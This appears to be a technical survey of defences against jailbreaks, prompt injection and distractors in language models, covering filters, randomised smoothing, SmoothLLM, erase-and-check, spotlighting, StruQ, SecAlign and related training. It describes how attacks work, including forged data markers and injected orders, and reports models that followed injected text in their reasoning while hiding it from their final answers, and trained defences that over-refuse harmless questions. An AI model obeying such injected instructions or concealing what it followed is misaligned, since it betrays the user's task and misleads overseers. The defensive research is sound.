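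The PIGuard result deserves some extra trust because three of the researchers behind *AgentDyn* had developed PIGuard to reduce false alarms and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Fomin found that ProtectAI's detector flags only 4.2% of harmless prompts, yet Li and colleagues saw it fail almost completely on *AgentDyn*. Repetition explains a little of the difference. An *AgentDyn* task takes about seven steps, and if each step carries a 4.2% risk of a false alarm, about 26% of tasks will have at least one. The rest presumably comes from the material, since the *AgentDyn* tasks are full of real instructions and web page code, while much of Fomin's harmless data consists of ordinary questions and requests.

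The trade-off looks worse for newer agents. Without any defence, the same attack template succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 0.9% of cases, so a filter has little left to prevent, at least until attackers find a better template. Yet when nobody attacked it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of its tasks without a detector, 13.3% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector.

### Comparing and combining the methods

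The methods differ in how much computation they need and in the range of attacks they cover. In the table, a "scoring pass" means a model reads the text without writing any, which takes much less computation than generating a new version.

| Method | Attack it can reach | Extra model calls | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | Misspellings | None with a dictionary; one with a grammar model | Alters names, code and dialect; misses synonyms |
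| Perplexity filter | Gibberish strings; some misspellings | One scoring pass | Passes fluent text; rejects short, technical or foreign text |
| Paraphrase | Gibberish strings; misspellings; some synonyms | One generation | Preserves injected orders or obeys them; lowers answer quality |
| Retokenisation | Some gibberish strings | None, but the prompt gets longer | Leaves wording intact; weakens refusals |
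| System 2 Attention | Distractors unlike the question | One generation | Keeps similar distractors; may drop needed facts |
| Injection classifier | Injected instructions like those in its training data | One scoring pass per text | Blocks helpful instructions; weaker on new kinds of data |

No single method works against all the attacks, but a defender can combine several. Jain and colleagues recommended paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. The windowed filter wrongly flags about 9% of harmless prompts, and paraphrasing carries a penalty of about 10%, so the average loss on harmless prompts would be a tolerable 1% or so, provided the flagged prompts suffer no more from rewording than others do. The drawback is that the detector doesn't flag a well-chosen synonym, so the synonym reaches the model without the paraphrasing that might have undone it.

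## Voting over altered copies of the input

A defender can make many randomly altered copies of the input, run the model on each and take the most common answer. The defender doesn't need to know which word the attacker changed, so the method can work against synonyms that a filter wouldn't recognise as an attack. The random changes only need to disrupt the attack more than they disrupt the task. For example, a review that has lost some random words or letters should still be clear enough to rate, but it may have lost whatever misled the model.

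Researchers call this randomised smoothing. They took it from image recognition, where the alteration is random noise added to the pixels. For text, *CluCERT* (2025) defines the smoothed model *g* as

$$g(w) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big[f(T(w)) = c\big]$$

where *f* is the original model, *T(w)* is a randomly altered copy of the text *w*, and *c* stands for each possible answer. Computing the probability exactly would mean running the model on every possible copy, so a defender estimates it from a sample.

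### When a majority helps

Suppose an attacker has changed one word of a review, and the model gives the right label whenever that word is missing. If the program masks 70% of the words in each copy, which means hiding them from the model, the changed word is missing from a copy with probability 0.7. With 11 copies, the probability that at least six get the right label is

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11} \binom{11}{t}\, 0.7^{t}\, 0.3^{\,11-t} \approx 0.92$$

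If the program masks only 40% of the words, each copy gets the right label with probability 0.4, and the majority is right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Adding copies makes the majority more likely to choose whichever label each copy is more likely to get. With 101 copies, the majority is almost always right in the first case and right about 2% of the time in the second.

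This calculation assumes that the copies are independent, which is true for any one text because the program draws each alteration afresh. But the copies all come from the same text, so an attack that survives in most of them will probably survive in most further copies too. A defender therefore can't put the average share of correct copies across many attacks into the formula. Suppose all copies come out right for half of the attacks, and only 40% do for the other half. The average is 0.7, for which the formula gives a success rate of 92%, but the vote succeeds against only about 62% of the attacks.

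### Masking words and sampling synonyms

The early text versions of smoothing defended small classifiers against word substitution. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replaced words in each copy with random synonyms and applied the method to BERT, a 2018 language model, on film and product reviews. Suppose the synonym list for "good" is "good, fine, solid, strong" and the list for "fine" is "good, fine, solid, nice". The two lists share three of their four words. If an attacker changes "good" to "fine", a random draw from the new list is still a word from the old list three times out of four, so the change can shift the vote by at most 25 percentage points.

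RanMASK, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, masks random words in copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the labels the model gives them. It needs no synonym lists. If an attacker has changed only a few words and the defence masks many, few copies will contain all the changed words. *RobustMask* (2025) argues that a few of the changed words are usually not enough to mislead the model, and applies random masking to protect models that rank search results.

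Masking can also remove the words the model needs. In the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is good and I left happy", a copy that keeps only "plot", "thin", "the" and "I" points to the wrong label. One remedy is to train the model on masked text. Another is denoising, in which a language model fills the gaps before the classifier reads the copy. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version for sentiment analysis in which the language model denoises its own input. Denoising requires an extra model run per copy, and it can also fill a gap with the wrong word. For example, completing "the acting is" with "poor" gives a fluent copy that produces a vote for the wrong label.

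### What a certificate proves

Smoothing can come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change from a stated set will alter the answer to a particular input. For masking, the argument is short. Suppose a text has *n* words, an attacker replaces *r* of them, and each copy keeps *k*. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced words is

$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

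If altering a copy removes all of the attacker's changes, the copy is identical to an altered copy of the original text, so the model gives both the same label. Suppose this happens in a share ρ of the copies. In the worst case, the model mislabels all the rest. If a share *p* of the copies of the original text get the right label, the right label keeps at least *p* − (1 − ρ) of the vote under attack. If that exceeds one half, the attack can't change the majority.

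The guarantee depends on three premises. The first is that the attacker replaces at most *r* words in place and makes no other changes, so the guarantee doesn't cover inserted sentences.

The second premise is that the model labels altered text accurately. With one replaced word and 70% of the words masked, ρ is 0.7, so *p* must exceed 0.8. A model that labels whole reviews perfectly may not reach 0.8 when it sees only four of 13 words. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed.

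The third premise is the confidence level, since the defender only estimates *p*. If all ten copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is above about 0.50. Showing that *p* exceeds 0.8 at the same confidence takes 31 unanimous copies, and more if any disagree. A vote over ten copies can therefore certify almost nothing in this sense, though it may work well in practice.

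Even a perfect model gets no certificate unless ρ exceeds one half, which severely limits how many changes masking can cover. The certified radius is the largest number of changed words that the guarantee covers. The table gives the highest possible radius for a 100-word text, calculated from the formula. The last column shows how masking affects the usefulness of a current type of model, using results from Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026). In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, they trained the open model Llama-3-8B on masked prompts and tested it on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each.

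| Share of text kept | Highest possible radius per 100 words | MMLU accuracy reported by Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 67.9% |
| 40% | 1 | 62.4% |
| 20% | 3 | 48.6% |
| 10% | 6 | 34.2% |

Cheng and colleagues claim much larger radii, including a median of eight tokens with 70% of the text kept, but their proof does not support this. The theorem requires the right answer to lead the other by more than 1 − 2ρ, whereas the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), which is larger by one. With 70% kept and a single changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1. The accuracies are also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 94.1% for the 70% setting on what appears to be the same test. The downward trend in accuracy is plausible, since a model can't answer a question from a tenth of its words.

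### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, brought voting to chat models, as a defence against jailbreaks. Their method has four steps:

1. A program makes *N* copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It inserts random characters, replaces scattered ones or replaces a continuous block.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be a simple program or another model, decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request.
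4. The program takes the majority verdict and returns one of the answers that agree with it, chosen at random.

The vote is on the judge's yes-or-no verdict, because free-text answers rarely match word for word.

The main test used machine-generated gibberish strings of the kind that perplexity filters catch. Without a defence, these strings succeeded in 98% of attempts on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2. With scattered characters replaced and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. A tied vote counts as a failed attack, so with two copies the attack has to succeed on both.

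Fluent attacks got past SmoothLLM more often. Against PAIR, which uses a language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary prose, SmoothLLM halved the attack success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, it reduced the rate by 60% on average, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, optimised against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, which did no better than the non-adaptive version. This is mildly encouraging, but the defence's own designers ran the test and tried only one way of adapting the attack.

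Random character changes also lower accuracy on clean prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. When a fifth of the characters were changed, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges wrongly count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

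Robey and colleagues propose avoiding the accuracy loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, and they report similar robustness for this variant. It is hard to see why this would work as described, because when alteration defeats an attack, the altered copies produce harmless answers, the vote finds no jailbreak, and the model answers the original prompt with the attack intact.

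SmoothLLM has a certificate too, but it depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the gibberish string change. They can then calculate how often a copy will be free of the attack and put that probability into the same kind of sum as in the example with 11 copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, in their 7-billion-parameter versions, and found that it fails. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

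$$\text{attack success rate}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

Six changed characters leave a success rate of about 4%, and on this curve no number of changes brings it below 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once *k* characters have changed. For *k* = 6 and ε = 0.05, they calculate that ten copies stop at least 95% of attacks. But their definition requires this probability to hold for each attack separately, while the curve averages over many attacks. If the same few per cent of attacks succeed on every copy, adding copies won't stop them. The analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the vote.

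Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, put SmoothLLM at 10 to 50 model runs per query. An agent that takes seven steps to finish a task would therefore need 70 to 350 runs instead of seven. Running the copies in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the number of runs. Over many prompts, the defence can take more runs than the attack, because an attacker can reuse a string while the defender must run the copies for every prompt, including harmless ones. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the burden, since the search for one gibberish string takes about 256,000 queries and their defence uses at most about 20. At 19 extra runs per prompt, the defender exceeds the attacker's total after about 13,500 prompts.

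### Erase-and-check: one alarm instead of a majority

Kumar and colleagues certify a different claim, that an attacker can't hide a harmful request from a filter by adding text to it. Suppose the attacker appends up to 20 tokens. The defence, called erase-and-check, makes shortened copies of the prompt by deleting the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a filter on the full prompt and each copy, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions must be the original request, so the method catches the disguised request at least as often as the filter catches the plain one.

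The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained and tested on 120 requests. Measuring the rate requires no attacks, and it holds for every string of the allowed length. A majority vote over the same copies could never certify additions longer than half the maximum number of erased tokens, because too many copies would still contain part of the addition.

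Rejecting a text when any one copy is flagged makes false alarms more likely, because each copy is another chance for the filter to be wrong. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But these prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, so erasing 20 often left no text to misclassify. If the addition could be anywhere, a 200-token text gives nearly 4,000 copies, and a filter that wrongly flagged one copy in a thousand, independently each time, would reject 98% of harmless texts of that length.

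The computing time depends on where the attacker can put the added tokens. With DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt took 0.3 seconds on one graphics processor. Checking for six tokens scattered through the prompt took 28 seconds, because the method has to try every combination. That means about 6,500 copies for a 14-token prompt and more than 80 billion for a 200-token prompt. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version, for attacks that add text to the end of the prompt, which checks a random 30% of the copies. It caught over 90% of the attacks they tried but has no certificate.

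Erase-and-check can label a request harmful if any one copy is flagged, because nobody gains by making a harmless request look harmful. This rule is not safe for a program that labels reviews, because an attacker may want to make a good review look bad or a bad one look good. Labelling a review negative if any copy is classified as negative would make the first attack easier.

### Smoothing for models that write

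Majority voting works for labels, but the summaries or translations a model produces from altered copies usually vary too much for any one to win a majority. SmoothLLM avoids this problem by classifying each answer as harmful or not and voting on the classifications, which works only if the defender knows in advance what a bad answer looks like. A judge can recognise a harmful answer much more easily than a summary that a distractor has skewed.

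*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends certificates to models that read images and write text, but it leaves text prompts to future work. Random alterations are harder to choose for text, because words have no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to a pixel. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses alterations that keep the meaning, because random characters reduce accuracy too much. Like a single paraphrase, such alterations should work better against word-level attacks than against distractors or injected instructions.

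### Changes outside the guarantee

A certificate for synonym substitution covers only the synonyms on its lists. If the list for "review" doesn't contain "critique", the guarantee doesn't apply when an attacker swaps one for the other, though the vote may still give the right answer. Longer lists cover more attacks, but they put worse synonyms into the copies, which lowers the model's accuracy on those copies. Masking covers any replacement word, but only for a small number of replacements, as the table shows.

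Distractors can be too long for a certificate to cover. A remark about the cinema's seats might take 15 tokens, so two such remarks would exceed a certified length of 20. Certificates that count replaced words don't cover added remarks at all, because adding text moves every later word to a new position. Masking may not help much even as a defence without a guarantee, since half of an irrelevant remark can be as distracting as the whole.

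An injected instruction is the hardest case, because it is written in the same language as the user's instruction and stays readable after much the same alterations. The models tested by Zhao and colleagues could still solve some problems in heavily misspelled text, and a model that can read its task there can presumably also read an injected order to translate the review. Kawasaki and Lee expect injections embedded in the meaning of a text to survive alteration too, but they did not test this. *SecInfer* (2025) reports a similar failure for self-consistency, a vote over several answers to one unaltered prompt. Most of the answers could follow the injected instruction, and the vote then selected the attacker's result.

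A defender can improve the odds by keeping the user's instruction whole and masking only the data. Cheng and colleagues similarly keep the system's text intact and remove tokens only from the user's text. If each copy keeps 30% of the data and an injected order works only when two key words survive, the order works in about 9% of copies and is easily outvoted. But if the order appears ten times in the document, both key words survive in at least one place in about 61% of copies, and the attack wins the vote.

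## Telling or training the model to ignore intrusions

Filters and votes leave the model unchanged, so an injected instruction that looks like ordinary text and survives in most copies still gets through. A defender can instead try to change how the model responds to such text. The easiest way is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model what to ignore. The defender can also train the model on examples in which the correct answer is unaffected by the intrusion, but this takes more work and requires either access to the model or a developer who does the training.

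### An instruction to ignore irrelevant information

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, made altered versions of 100 school arithmetic word problems by inserting one irrelevant sentence into each. In a problem about fairground tickets, for example, the sentence might give the distance a neighbour rides to the bus station. Some of the inserted sentences were on the problem's topic and others were not. Some named a relative of a character in the problem, and some contained a number similar in size to those in the original problem. The collection, GSM-IC, has 58,052 altered problems, of which the researchers used 4,000, or about 40 versions of each original.

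Their main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which is now only of historical interest. Given one worked example with the reasoning written out, it solved 95.0% of the original problems. The table shows how it did with the irrelevant sentence added.

| Prompt | Altered problems solved | Originals solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 72.4% | 6% |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
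| A worked example that itself contains an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% | 14% |
| Both | 78.1% | 17% |
| One worked example, majority of 20 answers | 88.1% | 30% |

The instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss. The wording mattered, because telling the model only to "solve grade school math problems" made no significant difference. On ordinary problems, accuracy was 58.8% with the instruction and 60.3% without it, which could be due to chance.

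The scores in the right-hand column look worse than they are, because even a model that solved each version with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, would solve only 13% of the originals in all 40 versions. The fall from 95.0% to 72.4% is also somewhat exaggerated. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky, so almost any change to the wording would have lowered the score. This selection doesn't explain why the model solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off the topic but only 63.1% when it was on the topic.

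The last row of the table shows self-consistency, which takes a vote over several answers to one unaltered prompt. It reduced the gap between clean and altered problems from 22.6 points to 7.9. Voting helps because a distractor tends to cause different errors on different attempts, so the wrong answers differ while the right ones agree. Answers that obey an injected instruction also agree with one another, so voting can fail against prompt injection, as it did in *SecInfer*.

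Self-consistency also raises accuracy on the original problems, so not all of its improvement on altered problems is a gain in robustness. With no worked example in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 29.0% to 64.3% on altered problems and from 44.0% to 76.0% on original problems. The gap between the two shrank only from 15.0 points to 11.7, and the method required 20 model runs per question.

Prompting does less for the newer models in *Lost in the Noise*, which tested a prompt designed to help a model find the relevant material in a long context. The prompt changed the average scores of two Qwen reasoning models under distraction by between −6.2% and +2.0%. Shi and colleagues used a different prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but these results give little reason to rely on a prompt alone.

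### Marking the data and repeating the task

An instruction to ignore orders in the data only helps if the model can tell where the data begins and ends. Spotlighting marks it. Before the data reaches the model, a program alters it in a recognisable way, and the instruction explains what the alteration means. There are three common versions:

- The program puts a marker before and after the data.
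- It puts a special character between all the words of the data, so that every part of the text carries the mark.
- It encodes the data, for instance by replacing each letter with another according to a fixed rule, and the model has to decode it.

If spotlighting puts fixed markers around a document, an attacker who knows them can forge the closing one and make the rest of the text look like part of the instruction. Choosing a new random marker for each request prevents this. Marking the text throughout is harder to imitate because the program marks the attacker's words along with the rest. Encoding the document separates it most clearly from the instruction, but a weak model will make decoding mistakes, which lower its accuracy on harmless documents too. In all three versions, the model still reads the injected order and may still obey it. Spotlighting also doesn't help against distractors,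 because it shows which text is data but not which data is relevant.

A developer can also repeat the user's instruction after the data. The reason for doing so is evidence that later text has more influence. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an embedded task lowered accuracy by an average of 48.7% at the start of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 60.4% at the end. *Lost in the Noise* also recommends putting the question after any retrieved material. Neither study tested a repeated instruction, so this evidence is indirect. Repetition adds few tokens when the instruction is short. It does not protect against a word-level attack on the instruction, because the copy contains the same altered word.

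### Adversarial training on altered prompts

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. In adversarial training, the developer reduces the loss on the most damaging version of each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta;\, x', y)\Big]$$

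Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *x* for a prompt, *y* for its correct answer and *A(x)* for the alterations allowed. The inner step searches for the alteration that worsens the model's performance most, and the outer step trains the model to still give the original answer. If the allowed alterations are misspellings, the model learns to label a review "positive" even when the options in the instruction are "positive" and "negatve".

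The inner search takes a lot of compute for a large model, since it may need many queries for every training example. A version that needs less compute generates the altered prompts beforehand, using random typing errors or synonym lists, and mixes them with clean ones. But this prepares a model mainly for the kinds of changes it was trained on, which may be why the models tested by Zhao and colleagues handled keyboard-like errors better than random ones.

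The method also assumes that *y* is still the right answer to the altered prompt. Some substitutions in *PromptRobust* changed the task, and training on those would teach the model to ignore what the instruction asks for. Misspellings are therefore safer training material than automatically chosen synonyms, although substitution harmed performance more in 2023.

### Separate channels for instruction and data

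Against injected instructions, a developer can train the model to take orders from one part of the prompt only. *StruQ* (2024) does this with structured queries, in which the instruction and the data occupy separate fields. The method works as follows:

1. A front-end program puts reserved markers around the two fields. It also removes any such marker from the data, so that an attacker can't forge one.
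2. The developer fine-tunes the model on prompts in this format. Some contain an injected instruction in the data field.
3. For those prompts, the desired output is the answer to the instruction in the instruction field, as if the injected one were not there.

The model thus learns by imitating correct answers. For a review that ends with an order to translate it, the target is the label "positive". *StruQ* reports that models trained this way were secure against a wide class of injections written by people, with little loss of normal performance. They were also more secure, though not completely, against attacks constructed by an optimisation program.

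SecAlign keeps the two fields and changes the signal. For each prompt with an injected instruction, the developer supplies two answers, one to the user's task and one to the attacker's, and trains the model to prefer the first. The usual technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_d \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

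In this formula, *y<sub>c</sub>* is the answer to the user's task and *y<sub>d</sub>* is the answer to the attacker's. *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and *π<sub>ref</sub>* is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before the training. The function *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. Unlike imitation, training on preference pairs also shows the model which mistake to avoid.

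The instruction hierarchy extends the idea from two levels to several. It typically ranks the developer's system message above the user's messages, and those above text from web pages and other tools. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model is trained to answer as it would have without the lower-ranked one. When the two are compatible, it is trained to follow both. For example, a developer's shopping assistant should reply in Spanish if the user asks it to.

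In tasks like those in *AgentDyn*, an agent has to act on helpful instructions in emails and notices. A model that learns never to follow instructions in the data field will fail at these tasks. The hierarchy in principle allows instructions that are compatible with the user's purpose, but the model then has to judge which ones are, and an attacker can try to make a malicious instruction look compatible.

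None of these signals deals with distractors, because a distractor, such as a remark about cinema seats, is data in the data field, where the model is supposed to read it.

### Embedded tasks and reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They placed a side task in the prompt, such as a competition maths problem, a programming challenge, a logic puzzle, a string of brackets to complete or a simple sum. They call these tasks distractors, but the tasks are injected instructions, because each came with an order to solve it and often with a further order, such as to choose a particular answer.

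The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four small open models. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice exam questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, depending on which of five side tasks was injected. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every side task. The injected text ordered the model to choose a fifth option, so a model that obeyed would get every question wrong. Confusion alone can't explain DeepSeek-R1's score, because guessing among the four real options would give 25%.

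Most of the drop in scores on this test seems to have come from the order. Orders without a side task also cut DeepSeek-R1's score to below 1% and Qwen-3-8B's from 84.0% to 1.6%. The side tasks mattered more on a test of using software tools, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.8% without an attack, 46.2% with orders alone and as low as 9.2% with a programming challenge.

A defender who reads only the final answers may miss such attacks. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to classify the responses of distracted models. It classified 75% of those from DeepSeek-R1 as following the injected text in the reasoning but not mentioning it in the final answer.

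To build training data, the researchers inserted side tasks into ordinary prompts and had three stronger open models answer them. A judge model separated correct, undistracted answers from the rest, then models and people checked further and selected the best. This produced about 5,100 good answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them, and 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad answer for DPO. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux. The attacked scores are averages over three side tasks (maths, programming and logic) placed in the middle of the prompt.

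| Model | Clean, before training | Attacked, before training | Attacked, DPO only | Attacked, fine-tuning only | Attacked, both | Clean, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 75.5% |

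Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain. DPO alone had almost no effect, and after fine-tuning it added two points at most. The 1,500 pairs may have been too few to change a model that started out obeying nearly every order, so this result doesn't rule out preference training as a defence against injections. The reasoning changed along with the answers. Qwen-3-8B worked on the injected maths problem or followed its orders in 94% of its reasoning texts after DPO alone, and in 17% after both kinds of training.

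The results on other tasks were uneven. When the models had to judge which of two answers was better, training with both methods raised Qwen-3-8B's score under attack from 5.8% to 57.3% but lowered Deepseek-Llama-8B's from 5.2% to 3.2%. On a test of how well models follow formatting instructions, the two Qwen models gained 5.0 and 9.7 points. The paper reports a gain of 39.9 points for Deepseek-Llama-8B on that test, but its breakdown by side task shows a gain of about two points. Clean scores on the tool-use test fell by 1.0 to 4.0 points.

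The main uncertainty is whether the protection extends to new attacks. The test used the same types of side task as the training data, and each type followed a fixed template. A model could therefore have learned only to skip passages that open like one of these templates. The test doesn't distinguish this from a general ability to keep to the user's task.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to improve reasoning, makes models easier to distract. Their table contradicts this, because the model trained this way scores higher with nearly every side task shown and lower without one. Swapped column labels would explain the contradiction, so the claim needs a second test.

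### Training against distractors that contain no order

*Lost in the Noise* covers text that is merely irrelevant. Its benchmark has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears in four versions: without a distractor, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. The table shows the share of its average score that each model lost when distractors were added.

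| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Similar text | Similar text, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

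The first three columns of figures use the paper's average, the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single low score can reduce it sharply. The loss of 80.6%, which the paper's summary rounds to "up to 80%", comes largely from one tool-use test on which the smallest DeepSeek model scored 0.8. The last column shows the losses recalculated from the same scores with the arithmetic mean. These range from 21% to 45%, which is still far more than most models would lose to ordinary typing errors.

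At one point, the paper overstates the effect of random text. It says random text lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0% to 60.5%, but its table lists 60.5% as the score with similar text. With random text, the model scored 90.0%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which worked well for Zhang and colleagues, mostly failed in this study. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on questions with distractors and tested each on the three kinds of distractor. The average score fell by 23% to 41% in eight of the nine combinations. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new material.

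The difference between the two results probably has two causes. Zhang and colleagues trained on carefully selected reasoning by stronger models, which is less likely to damage a model's own reasoning. Their injected tasks were also easy to recognise, since each contained an order to solve something else. A text that merely resembles the question contains no such order, so a model has to understand both the text and the question to see that the text is irrelevant.

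Reinforcement learning did better. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge rewards each one, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Rewarding only the correctness of the final answer raised the average in eight of the nine combinations. But this reward is the same whether the model used the right passage, guessed or remembered the fact. To check for this, an additional rationale-aware reward requires the model to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked section of its reasoning. The model earns this reward if a judge finds that the section matches a reference text.

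Adding the reward gave the best average of all the methods in every combination, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. For Qwen3-30B, the largest of the three models, it was between 2.1% and 6.9%. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports an improvement of 55.4%, but the improvement calculated from the individual scores is about 25%. The largest improvements, above 100%, were for the small DeepSeek model, where a change of a few points on one test can double the harmonic mean.

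Clean scores also rose, so the method avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and normal performance. However, it needs a reference text for every training question that should earn the extra reward. The researchers used the same procedure to generate the similar distractors for training and those in the benchmark. The questions differed, but a model may still have learned the style of machine-written distractors, which people's irrelevant remarks may not share.

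### Do trained defences recognise attacks or only their surface?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, argue that training against injected instructions often teaches a shortcut. If the attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt, contain certain words or concern a few topics, a model can reduce its loss by reacting to those features regardless of what the text asks for. It will then do well on attacks with those features but badly on harmless prompts that also have them.

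To test this, the researchers built three sets of harmless prompts and varied one feature in each:

- For position, they put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and scored the answers separately.
- For trigger words, they inserted a word that is common in attacks into a harmless prompt. As a control, they inserted a random technical term of similar length.
- For topic, they compared tasks from subjects that the defence's training data covered with tasks from other subjects.

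The researchers applied StruQ and SecAlign to two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral. The table shows the position results on MMLU and the refusal rate as they counted it.

| Model | First question: correct | First question: refused | Second question: correct | Second question: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 68.0% | 0.5% | 62.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 60.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
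| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 55.0% | 3.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 2.7% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 29.9% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 30.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 89.6% |

The defended models left many of the second questions unanswered. In prompts with five questions, Mistral with StruQ answered questions less often the later they appeared. A single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the control terms did not. Li, Yu and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 40% on unfamiliar topics.

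The seriousness of the position result depends on which field held the second question. Li, Yu and colleagues describe the defences as teaching a model to reject attacks, but StruQ and SecAlign train it to answer the instruction field and ignore any instruction in the data field. If the second question was in the data field, the model was trained to leave it unanswered. If both questions were in the instruction field, failing to answer the second is a real fault, and users who ask two things at once would notice it immediately.

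The scores on the first question don't depend on this distinction, and they also fell. Mistral lost about 15 points with either defence but refused no more first questions than before, so suspicion of attacks can't explain the loss. Fine-tuning on different material may have weakened the model's general ability, and the outputs of Llama 3 with StruQ did become shorter, with less written-out reasoning. A comparison with the original models can't show how much of the harm comes from the attack examples. That would require a comparison with models fine-tuned on the same data without those examples.

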